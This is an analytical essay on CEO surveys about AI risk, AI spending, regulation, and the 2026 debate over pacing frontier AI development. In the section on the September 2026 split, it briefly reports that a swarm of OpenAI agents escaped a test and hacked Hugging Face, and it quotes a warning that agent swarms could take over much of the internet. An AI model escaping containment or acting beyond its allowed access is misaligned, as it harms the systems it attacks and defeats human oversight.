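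Four reports cover the rest of 2026: Georgia CEO's *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2* (2026), Nordqvist's *CEO confidence turns positive as pessimism recedes, but investment remains cautious* (2026), EconoTimes' *U.S. CEO Confidence Index Falls to 46 as Economic Outlook Weakens* (2026) and Peck's *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* (2026).

| Quarter | CEOs | Confidence (50 is neutral) | AI among industry risks | Plan to raise capital spending | Plan to cut it |
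|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | Not given | 48 | 3rd (53%) | 22% | Not given |
| Q1 2026 | 142 | 59 | 1st (60%) | 35% | 11% |
| Q2 2026 | 141 | 47 | Behind geopolitics (62%) | 37% | 8% |
| Q3 2026 | 136 | 52 | 2nd (58%) | 31% | 8% |
| Q4 2026 | 131 | 46 | In the top three | 36% | 11% |

Optimism about the economy is a simpler explanation for the February jump in spending plans than worry about AI. The share of CEOs who expected the economy to improve rose from 24% to 43% in the same quarter, and companies tend to invest more when they expect growth. CIO Dive suggested that worry drove the jump when it wrote that the increase came "in the face of challenges from AI".

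Capital spending also includes factories, vehicles and buildings. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scored large American companies from 1 to 5 on how deeply they used AI, according to their annual filings, and found no significant correlation between that score and capital spending. The Board's figures are therefore not a proxy for AI budgets.

AI's lead over second-place geopolitics was also narrow, at about one percentage point, or one or two CEOs. If the late-2025 survey was about as large as February's and both were random samples, chance could easily have moved the AI figure by seven points but would rarely have moved the spending figure by 13.

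### What executives say about their AI budgets

BCG (2026) surveyed 2,360 executives, 640 of them CEOs, for its *AI Radar*. They expected their companies to spend about 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026, roughly double the 2025 share. When asked what they would do if those investments did not produce the financial results they wanted within 12 months, only 6% said they would pull back. Another 70% would continue as planned or change strategy, and 24% would add resources or hire outside experts.

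In the same survey, 82% of CEOs were more optimistic than a year earlier about AI's "ability to deliver value". Apotheker, in *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, described them more broadly as more optimistic about AI. A CEO who had come to believe that AI would soon be extremely capable might expect more profit from it and also fear it more.

Teneo, which advises chief executives on communications, surveyed more than 350 CEOs of listed companies with at least $1 billion in revenue for its *Vision 2026 CEO and Investor Outlook Survey*. Burns and Keary's *CEO and Investor Outlook Survey* similarly reports that 68% of these CEOs were increasing AI investment. Fewer than half of their companies' current AI projects had paid for themselves, according to Maruccia's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026*. In KPMG's autumn survey, Marketplace reported, nearly four in five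 American CEOs said AI would remain a top investment priority for three years.

Dataiku paid the Harris Poll to ask CEOs about their own jobs. In Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025), 74% of 504 CEOs in four countries said they could lose their job within two years if they failed to deliver measurable gains from AI. When Harris questioned 900 CEOs in eight countries a year later, 80% said their job would be at risk by the end of 2026 if AI failed, according to Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026). The six-point rise may only reflect the four added countries.

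All these sponsors gain when CEOs feel they must act on AI. BCG sells help with AI projects and ends its report by telling CEOs to make AI their key priority. Dataiku has the most direct interest because it sells software for building and controlling AI systems. Mollman (2025), in *The vast majority of CEOs are fearful of losing their jobs*, quotes Dataiku's chief executive, Florian Douetteau, on two dangers that the company's software is meant to help with: a CEO can go too slowly and lose the job to somebody keener on AI, or go too fast and break something.

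The figures may still be accurate, but a CEO can easily agree that "my job is at risk if AI fails" when the interviewer has just spent several minutes on AI. A CEO asked to list threats to the job without prompting might name a year of poor profits first.

### Worry about the company

The simplest explanation for why worried executives keep adopting AI is that they worry about what it will do to their company. An executive who fears losing customers to a rival's AI has a reason to buy more AI. If this explanation is right, worry and spending should rise together, and executives should also slow down projects that might go wrong.

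A company that spends too little on AI may trail bolder rivals, and one that spends too much may miss its earnings targets, according to CIO Dive. In Dataiku's 2026 poll, 65% of respondents worried more about investing too much while no supplier clearly led the market, and 35% worried more about investing too little. Apotheker reports that 60% of the CEOs in BCG's survey had deliberately slowed an AI rollout because of possible errors and malfunctions, which is an ordinary operational concern rather than a fear of catastrophe.

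Company reports show the same pattern. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% to 41.2%, and the share describing the company's own use of AI rose from 13.8% to 45.2%. In 2025, the most commonly mentioned risk was strategic or competitive (27.4% of reports), just ahead of cybersecurity.

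Jaworski and Sutton also tested whether their ten risk categories were missing anything by having the model generate its own labels for 96 risk passages. After they merged the labels into broad themes, none fell outside the ten categories, which include national security but not extinction. The sample is small, and company lawyers don't normally write about extinction, so the result is better evidence of what companies put in print than of what their CEOs think.

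In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues found that larger companies disclosed even less about AI risk. They searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's biggest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk, and estimated that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none. Those that did acknowledge risks mostly mentioned ones such as discrimination, fraud and privacy. Almost none mentioned AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities, which experts had judged to be among the most severe risks.

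Executives may also feel safer because they believe they can manage AI. Heidrick & Struggles' *2026 CEO & Board Confidence Monitor*, a survey of 1,921 CEOs and board members, found that AI was the fastest-growing concern, up 18 points in a year, while confidence in handling AI risk also rose. These trends are easier to reconcile if executives have failed projects in mind rather than extinction, which no company could claim to be getting better at handling.

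### A small chance and rivals who won't wait

The Yale poll and Gartner's survey of CIOs suggest that some executives do fear a catastrophe, and worry about the company does not fully explain why they keep adopting AI. They may think the chance is small. The May 2026 Conference Board survey offers a little support for this, because 56% of CEOs expected AI to have only a moderate impact on their industry, which is hard to reconcile with thinking that AI will probably kill everyone.

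If worried executives keep adopting AI because they think a catastrophe is improbable, we would expect those who think it is likely to adopt less. Nobody can check this, because no published survey appears to have asked executives for a probability.

Competition could lead even worried executives to keep adopting AI. On this view, a CEO who held back would lose customers to rivals who didn't, and would hold back only if the rivals had to as well. When BCG asked CEOs how they felt about investing in AI, 26% in Britain and 23% in the United States chose "pressured to act or risk falling behind", compared with 8% in Greater China and 3% in India. CEOs in India and China were much more likely to be confident that AI would pay off.

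So pressure from rivals motivates a sizeable minority in the West, but it can't explain most of the adoption. It may be stronger than those figures suggest, because BCG asked which answer fitted best, and a CEO could feel both confident and pressured. Dataiku found that 56% of CEOs thought competitors had a stronger AI strategy than their own.

CEOs also have personal incentives to keep adopting AI. Half of the CEOs in BCG's survey believed their job depended on getting AI right, and Apotheker notes that the median CEO stays only about five years. Most would have left before a disaster ten years away, but a board can dismiss them this year for falling behind. In Dataiku's 2026 poll, 83% of CEOs planned to have AI agents in full production that year, but only 31% were confident about deploying agents at scale. If both figures describe the same 900 people, at least 52% planned to go ahead without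 that confidence.

### One firm among a thousand

A CEO who thinks catastrophe is likely might keep buying AI even without rivals to fear, because one customer stopping would barely reduce the risk.

Suppose that 1,000 firms, each worth $20 billion, use AI, and that it adds $100 million to each firm's profits over ten years. Suppose also that their AI purchases together raise the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by one percentage point, with each firm contributing equally. The catastrophe would destroy all 1,000 firms and cost the world $50 trillion, including the value of the firms.

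| Who gives up AI | Profit each firm gives up | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Expected loss each firm avoids for itself | Expected loss the world avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | $200,000 | $500 million |
| All 1,000 firms | $100 million | 1 in 100 | $200 million | $500 billion |

For a CEO who counts only the firm's own losses, giving up AI means forgoing $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $200,000, so the firm keeps buying it. The other CEOs reason the same way. But if all 1,000 firms gave up AI together, each would avoid an expected loss of $200 million, twice what it gave up. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it arises here even though every CEO believes in the danger and has calculated correctly.

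The last column shows that one firm's restraint can matter, even though it changes the probability by only one in 100,000. That change is worth $500 million to the world, five times the profit the firm would sacrifice. The example therefore explains why a self-interested firm keeps buying, but it doesn't justify the decision, because a CEO who cared equally about everyone's losses would stop.

Competitors can change that answer. If the firm's customers moved to competitors, and those competitors bought 90% of the AI that the firm had given up, the chance of catastrophe would fall by only one in a million. The benefit to the world would be $50 million, less than the $100 million the firm gave up. With these numbers, the firm's loss exceeds the benefit to the world once competitors replace more than 80% of the purchases.

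The figures are made up, and the result depends most on the one-point increase. If the purchases of all 1,000 firms together added only a hundredth of a point, even a selfless CEO would have no reason to stop. If the catastrophe were extinction, the loss would be far larger than $50 trillion, and stopping would look worthwhile even for much smaller increases in probability.

### Whether adopters add to the danger

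A company that uses AI to sort invoices may not make a catastrophe any more likely. The AI experts in Saeri and colleagues' earlier study placed most of the responsibility on developers and governments. If they are right, the true figure for a typical adopter in the example might be close to zero.

Companies that adopt AI could contribute to catastrophic risk mainly by paying developers. Frontier developers spend their revenue on training more capable models, and orders from big companies help persuade investors to put in more money. But only part of a company's AI budget goes to these developers. BCG's figure of 1.7% of revenue covers data, staff training and outside partners as well as technology, so a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend $17 million, and a developer might receive a small fraction of it. If that company cancelled its contract, investors might replace the money,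 at least while they expected other customers to keep buying. They would be less likely to do so if thousands of companies cancelled at once.

Besides spending money on AI, companies can add to the risk through how they use it. A bank or power company that gives AI agents access to important systems could cause a serious disaster whatever happens at the developers. Many companies also rely on the same few suppliers. In Dataiku's 2026 poll, 76% of CEOs said they were too dependent on too few AI vendors, and Jaworski and Sutton found that the suppliers named in British annual reports clustered around a few large providers, led by Microsoft. A fault or an attack at one of them could hit thousands of companies on the same day. This would be a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one, and the adopters' own decisions, such as whether to keep a manual backup, would matter a good deal.

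Adopters might also reduce the danger by choosing suppliers with better safety records, which would cost them much less than giving up AI. The sponsors' published results don't show whether executives do this. Dataiku reported that 67% of CEOs had challenged a choice of AI vendor or platform in the past year, but not how many did so over safety.

### Do the worried adopt less?

The survey totals are not enough to explain why worried executives keep adopting AI. In the February Conference Board survey, 60% of CEOs called AI a top risk and 35% planned to raise capital spending. Those shares total less than 100%, so the two groups may not overlap at all. It is also possible that every CEO raising spending was worried about AI. But 89% of all the CEOs planned to keep capital spending level or raise it, so at least 49% named AI as a top risk and did not plan to cut spending.

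No survey of executives seems to have published a cross-tabulation of worry about catastrophic risk and AI adoption.

BCG's survey of 640 CEOs comes closest for worry in general. BCG sorted the CEOs into three groups. "Followers", who felt anxious or conflicted about AI, put 24% of their company's transformation budget into it, while "Trailblazers", who felt excited or prepared, put in 73%. This gap doesn't show that anxiety holds back spending, because BCG used a clustering method that built the groups partly from those two answers, so the groups were bound to differ on them. The remaining 70% or so of CEOs, the "Pragmatists", also felt excited or prepared but put in 27%, almost the same as the Followers.

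Apotheker, by contrast, reports that the CEOs most active in AI were also the most concerned about displacing workers, more so than those who admitted to worrying about AI in general. Apotheker thinks that CEOs who understand the technology better become more convinced that job losses are coming. The most active CEOs may also have been planning job cuts already. Neither explanation has much to do with extinction, but both suggest that adoption can produce worry, which would make a simple comparison of worried and unworried companies misleading.

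Jaworski and Sutton's totals allow a firmer calculation, though about company reports rather than executives' opinions. Of the 1,561 annual reports they processed for 2025, 1,023 mentioned AI, 108 of them only in general terms. At most 915 could therefore have mentioned AI risk or the company's own use of AI. Since 643 mentioned risk and about 706 mentioned use, at least 434 must have mentioned both.

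At least two-thirds of the reports that mentioned AI risk also described using AI, compared with at most 30% of the reports that did not mention risk.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this overlap. Large companies write long reports that cover more of everything, and a company that has installed AI has more AI risks to disclose. The classifier also overcounted AI use. When Jaworski and Sutton checked it by hand, only 57% of the passages it had labelled as describing AI use did so, which could inflate the overlap. Most importantly, the risks were almost entirely enterprise risks. For those, there is no sign that worried companies adopt less AI, and some sign that they adopt more.

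To test whether worry about catastrophe affects AI adoption, a survey would need to ask each executive for the probability of an AI catastrophe and the company's AI budget, then ask again a year later. If executives who answered 20% spent as much as those who answered 0.1%, it would seem less likely that they keep adopting AI because they think the chance of catastrophe is small, and the collective action problem would be a more convincing explanation.

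### The argument that companies are too slow

Ryan McManus, who advises boards and CEOs on AI and leads the New York chapter of a directors' association, thinks companies should worry more about delay. McManus made the case in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a commentary for Fortune published a week after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, citing AI's potential to end humanity. McManus treated a slowdown at the frontier developers as a separate question and argued that everyone else needed to speed up, because too few people knew how to use AI, some managers were protecting themselves, and competitors "won't wait".

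Some evidence suggests that adoption is slower than CEO surveys imply. Saeri and colleagues cite Census Bureau figures showing that 42% of American companies with at least 250 employees used AI in August 2026, up from 33% in January. Among all American businesses, the share was 22%. A company that could safely save money with AI but hasn't tried is missing out on those savings, and its customers may be losing out too.

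But the argument about competitors only works for individual companies. If every company sped up, none would gain on the others, although buyers might get cheaper or better products. The slow companies may also be right to wait, since fewer than half of the projects in Teneo's survey had earned back their cost. McManus's own main example, Ford, moved too fast. It installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems meant to replace experienced engineers, found that they fell short, and rehired veterans to train the systems. Ford later returned to the top of a leading vehicle quality ranking.

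McManus also points out that only 22% of S&P 500 companies disclosed that their board oversees AI. That is at least as good a reason for boards to learn about AI before their companies speed up adoption as it is for boards to learn faster.

The weakest part of the case is its separation of AI developers from other companies. If adopters' spending helps fund more capable models, a rush by every large company to adopt AI would speed up developers just as some of their own leaders were asking to slow down. If that spending makes little difference, McManus is right that a retailer can adopt quickly without making a catastrophe more likely, and the retailer's main concern should be adopting AI well.

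## What executives want from regulation and a slowdown

A CEO who keeps buying AI because one firm's restraint would achieve nothing has a good reason to want a law that restrains every firm. If this collective action problem explains much of AI adoption, worried executives should be asking for regulation while their companies keep adopting AI. Many executives do say they want more regulation of AI, but some may only want the law to settle who is liable when a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, which would not address the risk of extinction.

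### The Chief Risk Officers Outlook

The World Economic Forum's *Chief Risk Officers Outlook* (2023) seems to be the only published survey of executives that asked about slowing AI down. The Forum ran it in June 2023 among its own community of chief risk officers (CROs), the executives who identify and manage an organisation's risks. The Forum described this community in a July press release as 40 risk professionals from multinational companies (World Economic Forum, 2023).

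| Statement about AI | Share who agreed | Likely head count |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment are outpacing the management of ethical and societal risks | 100% | 23 |
| Regulation and guardrails should come faster | Over 90% | 21 |
| AI poses reputational risks to my organisation | About 75% | 16 to 18 |
| I understand how AI regulation will affect my organisation | 55% | 11 or 12 |
| Deployment should slow or pause until people understand the risks better | 43% | 10 |

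The Forum has 40 members but received only 24 responses, a number that FM magazine's *Mid-year considerations* (2023) also gave, and some CROs skipped questions. The notes under the charts on regulation and slowing give 21 respondents, which can't be right, because the charts include shares of 4% and one person in 21 would be 5%. Every share in the charts fits 23 respondents. On that count, the 43% who wanted to slow or pause were ten CROs, and the other 13 did not.

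Ten people is a small basis for a claim about CROs in general, and a shaky one even for a claim about this community. The share would fall to 25% if none of the 17 members who did not answer agreed with the ten, and rise to 68% if all of them did.

Some of the ten members who wanted a pause may not have worked in business. The Forum thanked 36 members by name, and seven of them came from the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, UNICEF, the UN refugee agency, the Red Cross, the European Commission and an American government lender. It did not say which members answered. If all seven answered and wanted a pause, only three of the ten were business executives. None of the 36 worked for a frontier AI developer.

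### Deployment or development

The Forum wrote that 43% of the CROs agreed with slowing or pausing the "development" of AI, and its press release also said "development". But the statement the CROs rated was about "the deployment of AI technologies".

Deployment means putting AI to use, as when a bank gives its staff a new chatbot, while a slowdown at the frontier would be about development. A CRO could want companies to stop rushing half-tested tools into call centres and have no opinion on whether OpenAI should train a larger model. The Forum compared the result with that spring's calls for a six-month moratorium, but those calls were about developing the most advanced systems. The 43% is therefore weak evidence of support for a slowdown at the frontier, although some of the ten may well have had one in mind.

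The statement about regulation is also ambiguous because it joined "regulation" to "guardrails", which can include a company's own checks. A CRO who wanted better AI governance but no new laws could have agreed with it. The figure of over 90% includes two CROs who agreed only slightly, but 12 of the 23 agreed strongly and only two disagreed.

At least 11 of the 21 CROs who wanted faster regulation did not want to slow or pause AI, since only ten CROs wanted that. That combination is reasonable for someone who thinks good rules would make it safe to continue.

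The same CROs also saw regulation as a threat. When the Forum asked for up to five external risks that were highly likely to hurt their organisation badly by the end of 2023, half chose changes in regulation and its enforcement, giving trade restrictions and rules on climate and AI as examples. At least eight of the 24 CROs must have both named regulation as a top risk and asked for faster regulation of AI. These answers are compatible because a rule can benefit a country while costing a company money. The Forum asked about AI rules in the context of risks "to economies and societies", but about the other risks in the context of the CRO's own organisation.

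More than half of the 19 CROs who answered one of the survey's questions said their organisation planned an AI audit within six months, to check that its algorithms were safe, legal and ethically sound. The Forum has not reported how many of these audits took place. Another CRO wrote that the organisation did not treat AI as a priority risk and that management was unlikely to change course.

### The 2024 edition

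The World Economic Forum surveyed 21 CROs in May 2024 for its next *Chief Risk Officers Outlook* (2024), but did not ask again whether AI should slow down or whether its regulation should speed up. It doesn't appear to have published an edition in 2025 or 2026. In November 2025 it instead published some members' thoughts on global risks, which Atkinson (2025) collected in *From a risky to a resilient future*.

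In the 2024 edition, CROs described the European Union's AI Act, which had just become law, as a short-term hindrance. They also said that complicated new requirements on subjects such as AI were raising costs and discouraging enterprise. The Forum listed further drawbacks of the Act, including a possible disadvantage for European companies, but it took these from an article by the consultancy Roland Berger, so it is unclear how many CROs agreed.

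The share of CROs who named regulation as a top risk rose from 50% in 2023 (11 of 22) to 67% in 2024 (14 of 21). CROs may have liked regulation until some was introduced, but an increase of three respondents can't establish that. The two surveys did not necessarily include the same people, and the category also covers trade, tax and data rules.

### Four wishes behind "more regulation"

Executives who ask for more AI regulation could want clear rules, a single national rule, limits on other companies, or limits on frontier development.

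Clear rules, even strict ones, would tend to speed up AI adoption. A hospital that doesn't know who is liable when a model misses a tumour may hold off buying the model until a law settles the question. Half of the CEOs in KPMG's 2025 survey named "lack of regulation" as an issue in bringing AI into their company, and they most likely meant a lack of clear rules.

That result is compatible with the complaint that rules slow adoption, which the Forum's CROs made in 2024 and which fits KPMG's finding that bank CEOs put regulation first among their concerns. A company can't tell what a law will require until it exists, and then it has to pay to comply. An executive who made both complaints would probably be happiest with rules that were predictable and cheap to follow. Some CEOs may also have chosen KPMG's option because they thought AI was dangerous and governments were neglecting it, and the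 published percentages don't separate the two groups.

**One national law.** A company that operates across the United States may have to follow a different AI law in each state. It could want Congress to replace them all with a single law, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption would settle who makes the rules but not how strict they are, since the single law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced or require almost nothing.

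A company that buys AI may want the law to make its supplier test models properly and pay for the models' mistakes. A company may also want rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

Speakers at the 2023 Yale summit disagreed about which companies to limit. Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted a commission modelled on the Food and Drug Administration to license AI, and something like a nutrition label so that people could tell real material from fake. Steve Case, the founder of AOL, was more worried about the big AI platforms. Case said they were letting start-ups build on their models because they were still competing with each other, but that past platforms had tended to shut such companies out once it was clear who had won. Case wanted a law that kept access open. Chief Executive reports that Blumenthal and Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, agreed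 that some regulation was necessary, but that there was little agreement on its form.

Licensing and open access could easily conflict. A licence that costs millions of dollars would keep out the start-ups that Case wanted to protect. Open access would put powerful models into more hands, and a licensing commission would exist to control that spread.

**Limits on frontier development.** A government could cap how fast developers make models more capable, or forbid them to train or release a model until it passes certain tests. Of the four wishes, this one most directly addresses the risk of extinction. The others can matter for smaller catastrophes. For example, a rule that made power companies test AI agents before connecting them to the grid would limit adopters, and it could prevent a disaster whatever developers did.

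### Yale's policy polls

The published questions from the 2023 Yale summit did not cover regulation. Sonnenfeld asked about regulation at the online summit in June 2024, but he was asking about social media.

Of the CEOs who answered, 85% agreed or strongly agreed that they favoured "stronger government regulation of social media platforms". About 96% called Section 230 obsolete. This 1996 provision protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Every CEO who voted supported the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that Blumenthal had sponsored with a Republican senator.

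These figures are very high for a group that usually complains about regulation. The most likely reason is that few of the CEOs ran a social media platform, so the rules would have applied to other companies. They might support regulating frontier AI developers for the same reason, but be less keen on rules for companies that use AI, since nearly all of their companies now do. The audience also heard an argument against regulation from Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, who said the cost of complying with cybersecurity rules would grow without making companies safer.

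At the same event, Roger McNamee urged the CEOs "to pause", and Chief Executive quoted the remark in its article's subheading. McNamee meant that they should stop rushing to adopt AI because it was not ready. That kind of pause requires no law, and it would slow frontier development only if developers lost enough money as a result.

At the 2025 Washington event, Sonnenfeld asked whether American free-market capitalism could compete with "the Chinese socialist market economy in the global AI race". Chief Executive reports that 73% said yes and 27% said no. The question assumed there was a race, and it is relevant to a slowdown because opponents often argue that one would let China overtake the United States. But the answers don't show what the CEOs thought of that argument. One who said yes might have believed that America was far enough ahead to be more cautious, or that it would stay ahead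 only if the government left companies alone.

The table matches the published questions to the wishes that could lie behind an answer.

| Question | Result | Wish it could express |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2023: faster regulation and guardrails | Over 90% | Any of the four, or better AI governance |
| World Economic Forum, 2023: slow or pause deployment | 43% | Limits on companies that use AI, and perhaps on frontier development |
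| World Economic Forum, 2023: understand the effect of regulation | 55% | None directly, though the other 45% might want clear rules |
| Yale, 2024: stronger regulation of social media | 85% | Limits on other companies, outside AI |
| KPMG, 2025: lack of regulation is an issue | 50% | Probably clear rules |
| Yale, 2025: the US can compete with China in AI | 73% | None directly |

No question in the table separately measures whether executives want limits on frontier development, and none mentions a uniform national rule, the policy technology companies have pushed for hardest in Washington.

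### What companies have asked governments for

Lobbying is better evidence of priorities than a poll, because it costs money and companies have to choose what to spend it on. But a trade association represents the members who pay for it, and the associations most active on AI tend to represent technology companies, so their lobbying may not reflect what executives in other industries want.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, signed an open letter asking the European Commission to postpone the main obligations of the AI Act by two years. A company that wants clear rules has a reason to ask for a delay if the law is about to take effect and nobody has finished the technical standards that explain how to comply.

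In the United States, most of the fight has been about whether federal law should preempt state AI regulation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the campaign for preemption, which continued into late November 2026, and notes that technology companies had lost the argument in both the Senate and Connecticut. The members of the trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, include Amazon, Google and Meta. On 2 December its head, Matt Schruers, was on a panel with a Utah lawmaker and a privacy advocate. The three held competing views, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

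The industry has a good argument for a single federal law, because an AI model is the same in every state and complying with 50 sets of rules would cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. But Congress may never pass a serious law. If it replaces the state laws with a weak one, the result is less regulation, and the companies that lobbied for it can still truthfully say they asked for a federal law. A federal "floor", a minimum that states could exceed, would avoid this problem but leave companies with the patchwork of state laws they dislike.

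In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill intended as a compromise. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", presumably including California's SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

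A company could support that draft only because of the three-year ban, and its support would look the same as that of a company worried about catastrophe. Surveys could distinguish the two by asking whether they would still support the draft without the ban, or without the duties on developers.

Neither the European letter nor the campaign for one rulebook called for slower frontier development, but that doesn't prove the companies behind them oppose a slowdown. Almost all of the Forum's CROs said in 2023 that regulation should come faster, but the best-known business campaigns since then have mostly sought to postpone rules or reduce the number of governments that can make them.

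### The split of September 2026

The heads of the frontier developers spoke about the subject themselves in September 2026. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) gives the background to their statements. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and the public had recently learned that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

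The most detailed call for a slowdown came from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei expected progress to "still seem fast". According to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the essay warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would exceed the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues used, though it would fall far short of extinction.

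Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected the reactions.

| Leader | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow the growth in capabilities; give outside evaluators the access an employee has; coordinate between companies and governments, eventually including China's |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress should be slower than it could be, but should not stop |
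| Elon Musk, xAI | Amodei is right; competitors should test each other's new models |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct; create a standards body, probably with industry money |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes deliberate pacing, but a handful of organisations must not control it |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should set its own safe pace |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Market forces are enough, without new laws |

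These public positions are not comparable with the survey results. The seven leaders did not answer the same question, and each was speaking to investors, lawmakers and employees, an audience that CEOs in an anonymous poll do not have. A count of four in favour and two against would not show what executives in general think. *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’* (Forsdick, 2026) reported that European leaders at Anthropic and Microsoft had joined the calls, but they work for Amodei and Nadella, so their agreement adds little.

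The positions are closer than "for" and "against" suggest. Altman said that pacing didn't mean stopping. Zuckerberg accepted that a company should go only as fast as it can train its models safely, and argued that the threat of lawsuits already gave companies a strong reason to do so. Much of the disagreement is about whether a company can be trusted to slow down on its own.

The main argument against Zuckerberg's view is that developers face the same collective action problem as adopters, since a company that delays a model for safety bears the whole cost. Liability helps when a court can trace the harm to one company and that company can afford to pay for it. It works poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because a bankrupt company pays only part of the damages, and it doesn't work at all for extinction.

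The same objection applies to Huang's position, which has the further problem that customers can only punish a company for dangers they notice. However, both positions look much better if the danger is unlikely. ABC News quoted Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks existential risk gets far more media attention than its likelihood justifies. If Das is right, coordination would have real drawbacks and prevent very little.

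### Whether a slowdown would serve the leaders

Many critics of Amodei's essay accepted that AI was dangerous but suspected that its proposal would benefit AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Trent wrote that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already there.

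Suppose, for example, that one developer is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same speed. If a rule makes both work at half speed, the second developer needs 12 months to get where the first is today. The leader's advantage has doubled in calendar time, so the leader can charge customers for the best model for longer.

But the result depends on how the rule works. If it slows only the most capable model and lets everyone behind continue at full speed, the second developer catches up after 12 months. Without the rule, it would never have caught up. A leader who wanted to protect its position would prefer the uniform rule, while a leader who mainly feared the next generation of models should be willing to accept the rule that slows only the most capable model. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis should be asked which of these they would sign.

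Critics also objected to AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law, which may prohibit competitors from agreeing to slow down their products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a way of conducting safety talks until Washington shows real leadership. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation and thought President Trump foolish for saying that none was necessary, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

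Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the outside evaluators, whom Amodei compared to bank supervisors. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a newsletter about the article, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that Anthropic's concern was not strong enough to make it delay its share sale. Karpf is right about the need for penalties, since an evaluator with an office and a company laptop can't make the company stop. But the evaluator can still find a problem and tell the public, which is worth something.

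In reply to the charge of self-interest, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation for years, even when this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture (an industry gaining control of its regulator). In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, which discusses an earlier essay, Ojha rejected the theory that Amodei was protecting a market position and saw someone close to the technology who felt obliged to describe what was coming. Ojha's impression that Amodei is sincere is not strong evidence, though.

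Better evidence is that Musk, Altman and Hassabis supported the proposal although their companies compete with Anthropic. If a slowdown mainly locked in Anthropic's lead, they would have had reason to oppose it. A slowdown could still benefit all four companies at the expense of smaller ones. The opponents had interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train larger models, and a slowdown could reduce its orders. Each company's position suits its interests reasonably well, so motives can't settle whether a slowdown is a good idea.

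The slowness of governments is also an innocent reason for developers to design the rules. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In 2023, all of the CROs likewise agreed that AI was outpacing the management of its risks. This is a good argument for letting developers start before a law exists, but a much weaker one for letting them decide what the law should contain.

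### What a slowdown would cost everyone else

Sonnenfeld now thinks the CEOs who answer most surveys would lose very little if the newest models arrived later. *The backwards AI pacing debate* (Siegel, 2026), written with Sonnenfeld and Henriques after more than 100 conversations with CEOs, policymakers and AI scientists, argues that large companies are already years behind the frontier, with data in poor shape, old software that is hard to connect, and few tasks that need the most capable model. In one survey the article cites, only 7% of organisations called their data completely ready for AI.

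In 2023, Sonnenfeld complained that the press had seized on alarmist concerns. Three years later, the co-authors write in the article that warnings of catastrophic or existential risk "can no longer be dismissed outright", though they call the near-term probability modest. They think it is reasonable to suspect that pacing is a marketing gambit before share sales, and they wonder whether developers need to slow their research or only take more care over what they release.

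Their economic argument is strongest for companies like the grocery chains and insurers that are common on Yale's guest lists. It is weaker for companies that write a lot of software or do scientific research, where a better model can be useful within days. It also leaves out the investors who have paid for data centres because they expect capabilities to keep rising quickly. A fall in the share prices of the companies behind those data centres would affect many firms that have never bought a frontier model.

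If the argument is right for most companies that adopt AI, their CEOs would lose almost nothing by supporting a slowdown, much as with regulating social media. A pollster could test this by specifying a loss, for example by asking CEOs whether they would accept a two-year delay in the next generation of models if it reduced their company's profits by 1%.
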